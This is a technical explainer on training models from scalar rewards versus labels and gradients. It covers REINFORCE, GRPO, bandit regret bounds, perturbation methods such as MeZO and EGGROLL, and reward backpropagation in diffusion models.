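Barto and Dietterich convert a supervised task into a reward task by giving larger rewards for smaller losses. In the four-option example, this means reporting 1 if the model's choice matches the label and 0 otherwise, without revealing the label.

Williams reports studies in which researchers trained networks with several layers or with loops on supervised tasks, using only reward feedback. REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and it often needed a carefully chosen reward function. Some of the more obvious reward functions had severe false maxima, which are parameter settings that score better than anything nearby but do not solve the task. These results show that the choice of reward function matters even when the correct answers stay the same. They do not show how much reward-only feedback would slow the training of a large model,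 because the networks were tiny by current standards and Williams describes some of the studies as preliminary.

Barto and Dietterich argue that there is generally no way to convert a reward problem into a supervised one. A supervised learner tries to reproduce a function that gives the right output for each input. In their simplest reward problem, the learner looks for the single output x* with the highest reward R(x*). It sees the reward for each output it tries, but it is never told what x* is.

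A learner could treat the rewards as labels by collecting pairs of outputs and rewards, training a model h to predict the reward, and picking the output with the highest prediction. Barto and Dietterich accept that this may work, but point out that it solves a different problem. Supervised learning would try to make h accurate across all the examples, whereas finding x* only requires h to have its maximum in the right place, even if it is badly wrong everywhere else. A model could also predict the reward well on average and still have its maximum in the wrong place. They discuss training h to rank outputs in the right order, but do not regard this as equivalent to supervised learning either.

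The asymmetry comes partly from what the learner is searching for. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop at the name, because the entry itself shows that it is the right one. But an option is the best only relative to the others, so even a learner that tries the best option first has to try worse ones to find that out. A label removes the need for this comparison by identifying the right option.

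A label contains more information than a score about the same output, but in tasks with many steps, a set of labels may not cover the situations in which the learner needs help. Barto and Dietterich imagine a system that learns to steer from a record of an expert driver. The record shows the correct action only for positions the expert reached, and a good driver never puts the right-hand wheels off the road. Even if the system copies the expert correctly 99.99% of the time, one mistake may take it to a position the record doesn't cover, and it may then crash. A system that learns by driving and receiving rewards gets information about the positions its own mistakes lead to. It can also become better than the expert. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from rewards, and human experts changed how they played certain positions after studying it.

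### One score for hundreds of tokens

A language model chooses one token after another, and often receives a reward only for the complete response. REINFORCE extends to this case without any new idea. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum with one term for each token. The update is then also a sum:

(r − b) × Σₜ (onehot(aₜ) − pₜ)

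where aₜ is the token at position t and pₜ is the list of probabilities the model gave at that position. (The sum is shorthand: the learner passes each term back through the network from its own position.) Every token gets a correction for every option in the vocabulary, and the same number, r − b, multiplies them all. Williams proved that the average of these updates follows the gradient of the expected reward, even though the learner never finds out which choices mattered.

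Each correct answer makes all of its tokens more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose a model may begin its answer with "So" or "Thus", and the choice has no effect on whether the answer is correct. Any one update may favour "So" for no good reason, but over many responses the updates for the two words cancel out. A word that improves the answer appears in successful responses more often than its probability would predict, so its updates do not cancel. The method is right on average, but its individual updates are noisy. Williams found that the version with one reward at the end was especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps.

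In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) also object to crediting every action with the total reward, and they describe a standard improvement. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the learner can leave those out when it calculates the action's weight. This reduces the noise in a game that awards points along the way, but it does not help a language model with a single reward at the end, because every token comes before the reward.

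Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually gets its baseline from a second network, called a critic, which learns to predict the reward. According to Shen and colleagues, GRPO reduces memory use by doing without this network. It samples a group of responses, scores each one, and calculates a weight for response i:

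Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO gives every token in response i the same weight, Aᵢ, so a single score produces an update for every token. It also limits how much one set of responses can change the model.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a correct solution is 300 tokens long, the update makes all 300 more likely, including those in a pointless detour. If a wrong solution goes wrong only in its last line, the update also makes the sound reasoning before that line less likely. The update for the 300-token solution includes a correction for each possible token at all 300 positions, but the evaluator supplied only one number for that solution.

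The group average includes the response's own reward, so it breaks Williams's rule that the baseline must not depend on the response the model sampled. Before the division by the standard deviation, this does little harm because, with eight responses, it shrinks the average update to seven eighths of its size without changing its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In the four-option example, if each option is a one-token response, the rewards in a large group have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The average GRPO update is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 times the supervised one, compared with 0.2 times for REINFORCE. If the correct option has a probability of 0.001, the factor is about 0.03 for GRPO and 0.001 for REINFORCE. GRPO therefore gives more weight to difficult prompts than REINFORCE does, which makes up for part of the difference between training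 on expected accuracy and training on log-probability.

The division does not make a rare success appear sooner. If every response in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the rewards produce no update. This happens in about 17% of groups of eight when the chance of a correct response is 0.2, and in more than 99% when the chance is 0.001.

### Keeping the loss and changing the feedback

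Learning theorists can isolate the effect of missing feedback by giving two learners the same losses but showing one of them less. They usually compare the learners by *regret*, a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that would have been best over the whole period.

In each of T rounds, a learner chooses among K options, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner sees all K losses after choosing, the best methods keep its regret to the order of √(T log K), even if an opponent picks the losses. If it sees only the loss of the option it chose, the best possible order is √(KT).

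A rough calculation for random losses shows where the two formulas come from. With full feedback, the learner observes every option T times, so its estimate of each average loss has an error of about 1/√T. The largest of K such errors is about √(log K / T), which adds up to √(T log K) over T rounds. With bandit feedback, the learner has to divide its T observations among K options. *Associative Reinforcement Learning* points out that a noisy reward forces the learner to try each output several times. With about T/K observations of each option, the error is about √(K/T), which adds up to √(KT) over T rounds.

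For a million rounds and 100 options, the formulas give about 2,100 for a learner that sees every loss and 10,000 for one that sees a single loss each round. For 10,000 options, they give about 3,000 and 100,000. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures are only orders of magnitude, but they show that the number of options has little effect on the first learner and a large effect on the second.

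In classification, the learner also sees an input in each round and has to learn a rule for labelling inputs. Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari studied this in 2008 by adapting the Perceptron, a supervised method. When the Perceptron makes a mistake, it adds the input to the weights of the correct label and subtracts it from the weights of the label it predicted. Their version, the Banditron, gets feedback only on whether its answer was right. It usually answers with its best guess, but sometimes picks a label at random. In every round it subtracts the input from the weights of its best guess. If its answer was right, it also divides the input by the probability of having given that answer and adds the result to that label's weights.

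The Banditron's average update equals the Perceptron's, but its guarantees are weaker. If some linear rule separates the labels perfectly and with a clear margin, the Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs. The Banditron's mistake bound grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds, partly because it has to keep answering at random on some rounds. If no rule is perfect, its regret may grow like T^(2/3).

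Hiding the labels can, however, increase regret by less than a factor of √K. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez et al., 2024) shows this for a learner that tries to do as well as the best of N candidate rules. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest regret it can guarantee is of the order of N + √T or √(KT), whichever is lower. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 labels and a million rounds, the first expression gives 2,000 and the second 100,000. The better result is possible because exactly one label is right in each round, whereas in the general bandit problem any number of options may be good at once. For a neural network, the number of candidate rules is so large that the first expression gives no useful guarantee.

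*Partial monitoring* generalises all these cases by describing a problem with two tables. Both have a row for each option the learner can choose and a column for each possible outcome. The first table lists the loss, and the second lists what the learner observes. In the four-option problem, the loss table has a 0 where the choice matches the correct option and a 1 everywhere else, and it can be paired with any of several feedback tables.

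| What the learner observes | Growth of regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
| The correct option, whatever it chose | √T |
| Whether its choice was right | √T |
| The correct option, but only if it gives up the round to ask | T^(2/3) |
| Nothing | T |

In the third case, the loss table has an extra row for asking, which counts as a mistake. If the learner asks n times, it loses n rounds and can estimate how often each option is correct to within about 1/√n. Acting on those estimates for T rounds adds a loss of about T/√n. With a million rounds, asking 10,000 times makes both losses about 10,000, which is T^(2/3). In the last case, the learner can only guess. If the same option is correct in every round, the learner will be wrong three quarters of the time on average, while the best option is never wrong.

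Every problem with a finite number of options and outcomes belongs to one of four classes: the learner can avoid regret entirely, or its regret grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T, apart from logarithmic factors. The four-option problem is in the √T class whether the learner receives labels or right-or-wrong scores, but the constant multiplying √T depends on the feedback and the number of options. Over a long enough period, either kind of feedback lets the learner do almost as well as the best option.

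## Training on a supervised loss without its gradient

REINFORCE usually differs from supervised learning in both its objective and its feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, a test can keep the supervised loss and the labelled data but have a program that holds the labels calculate the loss and give the learner only that number. In practice, hiding the gradient this way affects how quickly the learner improves, by an amount that depends on the task. The scalar objective therefore can't be why learning from rewards is slow, because learners with and without the gradient minimise the same scalar.

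### Estimating a gradient from random changes

A learner that receives only the loss can make a random change and check whether the loss rises or falls. Suppose the four-option model has probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), option 2 is correct, and the loss is 1.609. The learner adds the random numbers (0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0) to the logits, and the loss falls by 0.013. This drop doesn't identify which of the three changes helped, so the learner moves those three logits further in the direction of their noise, and furthest where the noise was largest. If the loss had risen, it would have moved them the other way.

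This update correctly raises option 2's logit and lowers option 3's, but it wrongly raises option 1's. Such mistakes cancel out over many tests. When the noise is small, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all the logits, of each logit's derivative times its noise. To find option 1's derivative, the learner multiplies the change in the loss by the noise on option 1 and averages over many tests. The terms from the other logits average to zero, because their noise is independent of option 1's and is positive as often as negative. This leaves option 1's derivative times σ², the variance of the noise, so the learner divides by σ².

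*Node perturbation* applies this method to the outputs of a layer:

ΔW = −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)ξxᵀ

Here W is the layer's weights, η is the learning rate, x is the vector of inputs to the layer, and ξ is the random noise added to its outputs. E is the loss without the noise, and E′ is the loss with it. Each weight changes by the estimated correction for its output times its input. Backpropagation does the same with an exact correction.

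*Weight perturbation* adds a separate random number to every weight instead:

ΔW = −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)ψ

where ψ is the noise on the weights. This version needs no information about how the network works, not even the inputs to each layer.

Both estimates are right on average, but a single one is very noisy. With small Gaussian noise on d numbers, the average squared error of one estimate is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. To bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gradient's length, a learner must average 500 tests if it adds noise to the four logits, or 900 if it adds noise to the eight weights of the last layer. REINFORCE needed 400 draws for the same relative accuracy on this example, or about 270 with a baseline. Weight perturbation on a model with a billion parameters would need a hundred billion tests for the same accuracy.

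Even an exact measurement of how the loss changes along a random direction gives a high-variance estimate of the gradient. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) calculate this rate of change exactly from a differentiable loss, instead of comparing two losses. The variance still grows with the number of perturbed quantities, because one rate of change gives very little information about a million separate derivatives. They show that adding noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights reduces the variance by a factor equal to the number of inputs to each unit. They also split the network into parts with their own losses, so that each loss is used to train fewer parameters. The resulting method matched backpropagation on two small image datasets, but not on the much larger ImageNet.

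*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports that Züge and colleagues found that weight perturbation can match or beat node perturbation, depending on the length of each trial and the task's effective dimensionality. Node perturbation adds new noise to each output as a trial goes on, whereas weight perturbation can keep the same noise throughout.

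*Evolution strategies*, which take their name from a loose analogy with biological evolution, test many changes at once. The learner makes N copies of the model, adds different noise σvᵢ to the parameters μ of each copy, and records each copy's score f, for which it can use the loss with its sign reversed. It then updates the parameters:

μ ← μ + α × (1/Nσ) × Σᵢ f(μ + σvᵢ)vᵢ

where α is the learning rate. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive this rule from the same identity as REINFORCE, except that the learner draws parameters at random instead of outputs. The objective becomes the average score over nearby parameter settings. That average varies smoothly even when the score itself jumps, so evolution strategies can train on accuracy, or train a network whose units switch abruptly between on and off. Many versions test vᵢ and −vᵢ as a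 pair on the same examples. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything they share, such as the difficulty of the examples.

### Three ways to train the same network

Werfel and colleagues calculated how much slower learning is without the gradient, using a network simple enough that its learning curves have exact formulas. The network has N inputs and M outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A second network of the same kind, with fixed weights, supplies the targets, so a perfect solution exists. At each step the learner receives one random input and updates its weights by gradient descent, node perturbation or weight perturbation. All three methods minimize the same squared error.

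Apart from a small constant that comes from the noise, each step multiplies the average error by

1 − 2η + Dη²

The 2η term is the decrease in error from the average update, which is the same for all three methods. The Dη² term is the increase in error from the random part of the update. D is N + 2 for gradient descent, (M + 2)(N + 2) for node perturbation and (MN + 2)(N + 2) for weight perturbation. Raising the learning rate η increases both terms, but the second grows faster. The error shrinks fastest at η = 1/D, where each step multiplies it by 1 − 1/D. For large networks, this gives the factors in the table, which also lists step counts for N = 20 and M = 25.

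| | Error multiplied at each step by | Steps to cut the error to 37% | Steps to cut it to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 − 1/N | 20 | 140 |
| Node perturbation | 1 − 1/(MN) | 500 | 3,500 |
| Weight perturbation | 1 − 1/(MN²) | 10,000 | 69,000 |

Without the large-network approximation, the figures in the middle column are about 22, 590 and 11,000. Werfel and colleagues simulated a network of this size 100 times with each method, and the average curves agreed with the theory.

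Even gradient descent needs about N steps, because inputs can vary in N independent directions and each example gives information about the weights for only one input. Node perturbation is slower by a factor of M, the number of outputs, because it receives a single change in the loss for all the outputs instead of a direction for each. Weight perturbation is slower by a further factor of N because it doesn't use the inputs to turn a correction for an output into corrections for its weights.

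Testing the weights one at a time would let the learner use a learning rate about MN times larger, but there would be MN weights to get through, so training would be no faster. In the 2005 journal version of their analysis, Werfel and colleagues report that changing all the weights together is faster, but only by a factor that does not depend on the size of the network.

The three learning curves become nearly identical if the learning rate is small enough. When η is far below 1/D, Dη² is negligible and every method multiplies the error by about 1 − 2η at each step. For the network in the table, a learning rate of 0.00001 would cut the error to 37% of its initial value in about 50,000 steps with the gradient or node perturbation, and about 53,000 with weight perturbation. The individual updates still look completely different, but the weights move so little at each step that the learner in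 effect averages thousands of tests at almost the same point, and the random parts cancel.

The gradient is still useful even though the curves are equal. With a larger learning rate, gradient descent could have reached the same error in 22 steps, and the small one makes it more than two thousand times slower. The result does show that the perturbation methods optimize the same objective and can follow the same path as gradient descent, so their disadvantage is speed.

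A learner with noise of a fixed size also stops improving at a small positive error, because close to the solution, noise in almost any direction makes the error worse. Using less noise reduces this remaining error, though the noise can't be zero.

Werfel and colleagues also tried a two-layer network of nonlinear units, with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. At a learning rate of 0.0004, all three methods gave the same learning curve. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed as well. As in the linear network, the noisiest method became unstable at the lowest learning rate.

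When there are few outputs, node perturbation can come close to the speed of gradient descent, regardless of how many weights the network has. With a single output, it is only three times slower according to the exact formula. Werfel and colleagues describe their inputs, which vary equally in every direction, as something of a worst case. The perturbation methods could do better if the inputs varied mostly in a few directions, and Werfel and colleagues warn in the journal version that the factors of M and N are not universal.

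### The price for any method

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved limits that apply to every possible algorithm. The learner adjusts d parameters to minimise an average loss over random examples. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Suppose the goal is to get within ε of the lowest possible loss, and the learner receives a new example at each step.

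| What the learner sees for each example | Steps needed, ignoring constants | With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | 1/ε² | 10 thousand |
| The loss at two parameter settings | d/ε² | 10 million |
| The loss at one parameter setting | at least d²/ε² | 10 billion |

A second evaluation is valuable because examples differ in difficulty. A single loss of 3.0 could come from bad parameters or a hard example. Testing two parameter settings on the same example removes this uncertainty, since its difficulty doesn't change. REINFORCE without a baseline had the same problem when the rewards were 100 and 101.

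If the learner can evaluate m settings for each example, it needs about 1/m as many steps. This holds until m reaches d, when the learner does as well as it would with the gradient. The total number of evaluations stays about the same, so a learner with many processors can save time and data by testing many changes in parallel, but it saves no computation.

These bounds show only that some convex problems with d parameters are this hard. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and it may be much easier than the number of parameters implies.

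### Fine-tuning when few directions matter

In a model with a billion parameters, the update from a single test is typically about 30,000 times as long as the gradient, and almost all of that length is random. The random part makes the model worse only in directions where the loss curves upwards, so the parameters can drift harmlessly in directions where the loss is flat.

*Effective rank* measures how many directions matter in this sense. It is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If a hundred directions have a curvature of 1 and the other billion have none, the effective rank is 100. If the other billion each have a curvature of one millionth, they add 1,000, and the effective rank is 1,100. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the effective rank near the current parameters is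 at most r, perturbation methods are slower than gradient descent by a factor proportional to r, however many parameters there are.

Checking this condition directly on a large language model would have taken too much computation, so they point to measurements on other neural networks and to earlier evidence that fine-tuning can work while adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. Their own experiments provide indirect support. Learning was not much faster when they trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which makes sense if the number of parameters does not limit its speed.

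Their method, MeZO, draws random noise z for all the parameters θ and calculates the loss L on the same batch of examples with the noise added and with it subtracted:

g = (L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the noise. The program then subtracts ηgz from the parameters. It regenerates z from a random seed whenever it needs it, so training takes no more memory than running the model. On one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, while ordinary fine-tuning could train one with 2.7 billion.

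Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on eleven tasks. On seven of them, MeZO or one of its variants beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it. That count somewhat overstates MeZO's performance, because on two of the seven, ordinary fine-tuning left the model worse than it had been before any training. On CB, a language-understanding task, MeZO reached 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 83.9%. MeZO took 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning 625, a ratio of 32, which is large but far smaller than the number of parameters. Each MeZO step also takes less GPU time, and in a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the whole run took half as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning.

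The largest model had 66 billion parameters. Anyone with the original model could rebuild the fine-tuned version from one random seed and 20,000 values of g, which take up 40 kilobytes at two bytes each. One number per step can therefore be enough to usefully adjust 66 billion parameters, but only because backpropagation had already trained the model on a great deal of text. Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO worked only when they phrased each task as a text prompt, which made the task resemble the model's original training.

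They also compared two scalar objectives using the same perturbation method. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of RoBERTa-large (350 million parameters) on three classification tasks.

| | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.0 | 50.2 | 32.0 |
| Backpropagation on cross-entropy | 93.9 | 88.7 | 97.3 |
| MeZO on cross-entropy | 93.3 | 83.0 | 94.3 |
| MeZO on accuracy | 92.7 | 82.7 | 68.6 |

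On TREC, a question-classification task, replacing the gradient with loss values lowered the score by 3 points, and replacing the loss values with accuracy values lowered it by another 26. Both versions of MeZO learn from scalars, but accuracy, unlike cross-entropy, often stays the same after a slight change to the parameters. On the other two tasks, the choice of objective hardly mattered. Malladi and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, but the TREC result shows that two scalars calculated from the same labels can differ greatly in how useful they are for training.

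Later methods try to reduce the noise further. Some change only part of the model or restrict the noise to fewer dimensions, which limits the possible updates. Others improve the estimate itself, but according to *GRZO* (2026), each needs more runs of the model, more memory or both.

### Training from scratch

Inoue trained networks from random initial parameters to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images, using weight perturbation on the cross-entropy loss. After ten passes through the data, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached 90.2% accuracy with weight perturbation and 97.4% with backpropagation. Weight perturbation reached about 97% after 450,000 updates on batches of 10,000 images, which is 75,000 passes through the data. Backpropagation's best result was 97.5% to 98%.

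Deeper networks were harder to train. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% accuracy in ten passes, and in a longer run with batches of 4,000 images, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or averaging over several perturbations made training more stable, but the deep networks never matched backpropagation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that node perturbation approaches backpropagation's results when the inputs to each layer are decorrelated.

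Sometimes the loss has no useful gradient. Units in a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change a unit's output. Developers usually train these networks by backpropagation, substituting a smooth derivative for the true one. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, used only cross-entropy values and reached 79.21% accuracy on a version of MNIST for spiking networks, compared with 94.03% using the substitute derivative. Their evolution strategy ran for only 100 updates, so the gap may reflect a small computing budget as well as the method.

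Patankar and Gowda used EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced to make evolution strategies practical for large models. The usual approach draws a random number for every weight in every copy of the model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 16.8 million numbers per copy. EGGROLL can instead draw one random column and one random row, 8,192 numbers in all, and multiply them to get noise for the whole matrix. The copies can then share most of their calculations, which made training over a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters.

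Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model to predict text one character at a time. Each update used 16 sequences of text, and the number of copies of the model, or *population*, ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. The copies came in pairs, with opposite noise added to their weights. EGGROLL recorded only which copy in each pair predicted the text better, as 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie, so the learner received even less information than a full loss value for each pair. It multiplied each pair's noise by this result, added up the products for each weight, and moved the weight one step up or down if the total was large enough.

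With the largest population, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. (Guessing uniformly among 256 possible bytes would give 8.) A transformer, the usual type of network for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. This shows that comparisons of loss values can train a language model from scratch, but not that they are better than gradients, because the two runs differed in much more than feedback:

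- The EGGROLL model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward, and the other model was a transformer. Both had six layers and a width of 256.
- The EGGROLL model's weights were 8-bit integers and it used only integer arithmetic, while the transformer used 32-bit floating-point numbers.
- The largest EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.
- The transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter, so the baseline may have been weak.

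Comparing population sizes is more informative because the model and data stay the same. Sarkar and colleagues found that a population of 2, which tests a single random direction per update as MeZO does, performed far worse than large populations. But it also used far less computation, so the experiment shows that more tests help with the same data, not that they help with the same amount of computation.

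The 2026 analysis by Kaya and Hashemi, in *EGGROLL, UNROLLED*, helps to explain the result. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, and noise made from r column-and-row products, they show that the average squared error from testing one pair is

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

times the squared length of the gradient, assuming that the loss changes in proportion to the noise. The mn + 1 is the error with independent noise on every weight, and the last term is the extra error from EGGROLL's cheaper noise. With one product and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the extra error is only 0.098%. EGGROLL therefore makes each test much cheaper at almost no cost in accuracy, but it does nothing about the much larger error that comes from having so many weights.

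Sarkar and colleagues' language model had about 4.9 million parameters. If the same reasoning holds across the whole model, the typical error with a single pair is about 2,200 times as long as the gradient. With 524,288 pairs, it is about three times as long, not counting the information lost by recording only which copy did better. That error is still large, but it can average out over a reasonable number of updates. MeZO can work with one pair per step on a far larger model, probably because few directions matter in fine-tuning.

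A larger population can't make up for a lack of text. With batches of four sequences, Sarkar and colleagues got nearly the same loss from 262,144 copies as from 1,048,576. The extra copies gave a more accurate gradient for those four sequences, but no information about others. They found that, as a rough rule, a population needed at least one sequence for every 4,096 copies to perform near its best. By that rule, the largest population needed at least 256 sequences per update instead of 16.

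Kaya and Hashemi found that EGGROLL's noise can bias the average update as well as make it less accurate. The average update equals the gradient if the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, but it may not for other losses. They construct an example in which it pushes the weights away from the best solution. Smaller noise or more column-and-row products reduce the bias.

Their improved method, LOO-ROLL, drops the pairs and compares each copy's score with a baseline, the average score of all the other copies. Each evaluation then tests a new direction, so the same number covers twice as many directions and halves the average squared error. They tested it on fourteen tasks in which already trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters learned from scores. Given the same training time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL on eleven tasks and significantly worse on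 none.

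## Rewards that can be differentiated

MeZO and EGGROLL train a model without the gradient of its loss, even when someone else has the correct answers. A learner can also have a gradient but no correct answer. No single picture of a fox is the correct one, but a neural network trained on people's ratings can score any picture. Backpropagation can then calculate how the score would change with each pixel, which gives the learner a direction for each output without a target.

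### Predicting the reward

Many rewards come from a person, a game or a physical process, and have no formula to differentiate. Munro, in *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (1987), trained a second network to predict the reward and differentiated the prediction instead. The first network, LOWNET, turns an input into a response. The second, HIGHNET, predicts the reward from the input and the response. HIGHNET learns by ordinary supervised learning, with the actual reward as its target. LOWNET then adjusts its weights to raise the predicted reward. Backpropagation through HIGHNET calculates how fast the prediction changes with each of LOWNET's outputs, so every output gets its own correction even though the environment supplies only one number per attempt.

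In the first experiment, LOWNET had two inputs, each either −1 for "false" or +1 for "true", and had to learn two outputs, the logical AND and OR of the inputs. The reward was at most 0.8 and fell exponentially with the distance between the response and the correct one. The reported figures fit the formula 0.8 × e^(−2 × distance). A reward of 0.264 therefore means the response is 0.55 away from the correct one, but does not indicate in which direction.

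Munro trained HIGHNET first, on random responses. After 50,000 to 60,000 examples it had located the peak of the reward, though it was inaccurate elsewhere. Munro then froze HIGHNET and trained LOWNET to maximise the prediction, so from that point the actual reward had no influence on learning. When the inputs were "false" and "true", the correct response was (−1, 1), and LOWNET progressed as follows:

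| Examples seen by LOWNET | Response | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −0.596, 0.620 | 0.829 | 0.264 |
| 100,000 | −0.825, 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.507 |

The predicted and actual rewards were the same for "true" and "false". Both predictions were higher than any reward the environment could give. Training on the whole range of outputs was too slow, so HIGHNET had trained only on responses in which each output was at one extreme or the other, and it had to estimate the reward for everything in between. Its estimates were far too high, but they still rose towards the correct response, and the actual reward nearly doubled.

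A second experiment added a third input that reversed both answers. For one of the eight input patterns, the correct response was (−1, −1), and after 300,000 examples LOWNET was still producing (−0.896, 0.999). HIGHNET predicted a suitably low reward of 0.066 for this response. But the derivative of that prediction gives only the effect of small changes to the response, and the second output had to cross its entire range to reach the right answer.

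Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart's "distal teacher" applies the same idea when the learner knows the right result but not the action that would produce it. The learner trains a model of how its actions lead to results, then backpropagates the error in the result through that model. Barto's simulated arm could have learned this way. *Deterministic policy gradients* extend the idea to long tasks. A critic network Q predicts the total future reward from a situation and an action a, and the learner changes its parameters θ along ∂Q/∂a × ∂a/∂θ. The first factor gives the direction to change the action, and the second converts that into parameter changes.

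### Direction without a destination

In the squared-error example, a model outputs 3 and the derivative of the loss is 2. Anyone who knows that the loss is half the squared error can work out that the target is 1. Much less can be worked out from the derivative of a score whose formula is unknown. If the score falls at a rate of 2 as the output y rises past 3, the formula might be −½(y − 1)², which is highest at 1, or −(y − 2)², which is highest at 2. The output should go down in both cases, but it is impossible to tell how far from the derivative alone. The score might even have a higher peak at 10, which a learner following the derivative from 3 would never find.

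A reward gradient describes how the score rises near the output the learner tried. Like a supervised gradient, it gives a separate instruction for every output, but the learner may have to try many outputs in turn before it finds a good one. The learner may also end up at an output that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

### The same reward with and without its gradient

Image generation offers the clearest comparisons. A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and running a network, typically about 50 times, that removes some of the noise each time. Developers often want to fine-tune such a model so that people like its images more. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a person's preference has no derivative, but a network that imitates it does. Early methods ignored this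 derivative. For example, Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO) uses a policy gradient and treats the network's score as a black-box reward.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that backpropagates the reward score through the image and the denoising steps to the model's weights. The reward came from a network that predicts how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO reached an average score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. DRaFT maximised the same reward more than 200 times faster.

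Also in 2023, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues tested a similar method, AlignProp, on several rewards in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. On a reward model trained on nearly 800,000 human choices between images, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. The table shows the average scores on new prompts after 100 passes through the training prompts.

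| | Beauty score, animals | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

People also compared pairs of images without seeing the scores. They preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82.4% of the time, and found AlignProp's images more consistent with the prompt 63.6% of the time. The gain therefore extended beyond the score that AlignProp was maximising.

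Neither method in these comparisons had a correct image to copy, and the same network scored both, so a missing target cannot explain why DDPO was slower. The exact ratios depend on other details of the methods, but most of the gap is probably because DDPO learned without the reward's derivative.

Computing the derivative takes a lot of memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that storing the intermediate numbers for all 50 denoising steps would take about a terabyte. Training small added matrices in place of the full weights halved this, and recalculating most of the numbers during the backward pass reduced it to 15 gigabytes. Each training step then took about twice as much computation, but this increase is small compared with the savings from needing far fewer steps.

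### Choices that cannot change gradually

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a language model's choice of token cannot change by a small amount. Suppose the four-option model samples option 1 and a reward model scores it. If one logit had been slightly different, the model would almost certainly have drawn the same option and received the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to the logits is therefore zero, except at the rare points where the choice switches and the score jumps. A differentiable reward model does not help by itself, because the gradient cannot pass back through the sampling step to the logits.

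*Gumbel-softmax* replaces the sampling step with a smooth approximation. A program can sample an option by adding a random number to each logit and picking the largest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects each option with exactly its softmax probability. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the smooth version:

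y = softmax((z + g)/τ)

Here z is the list of logits, g is the list of random numbers, and τ is a *temperature*. Suppose the four totals are −0.59, −0.11, −1.91 and −1.90, so option 2 has the highest total. With a temperature of 1, y is about (0.32, 0.51, 0.08, 0.09), and with a temperature of 0.1, it is about (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0). In both cases, a small change in a logit changes y, so the derivative can pass through y.

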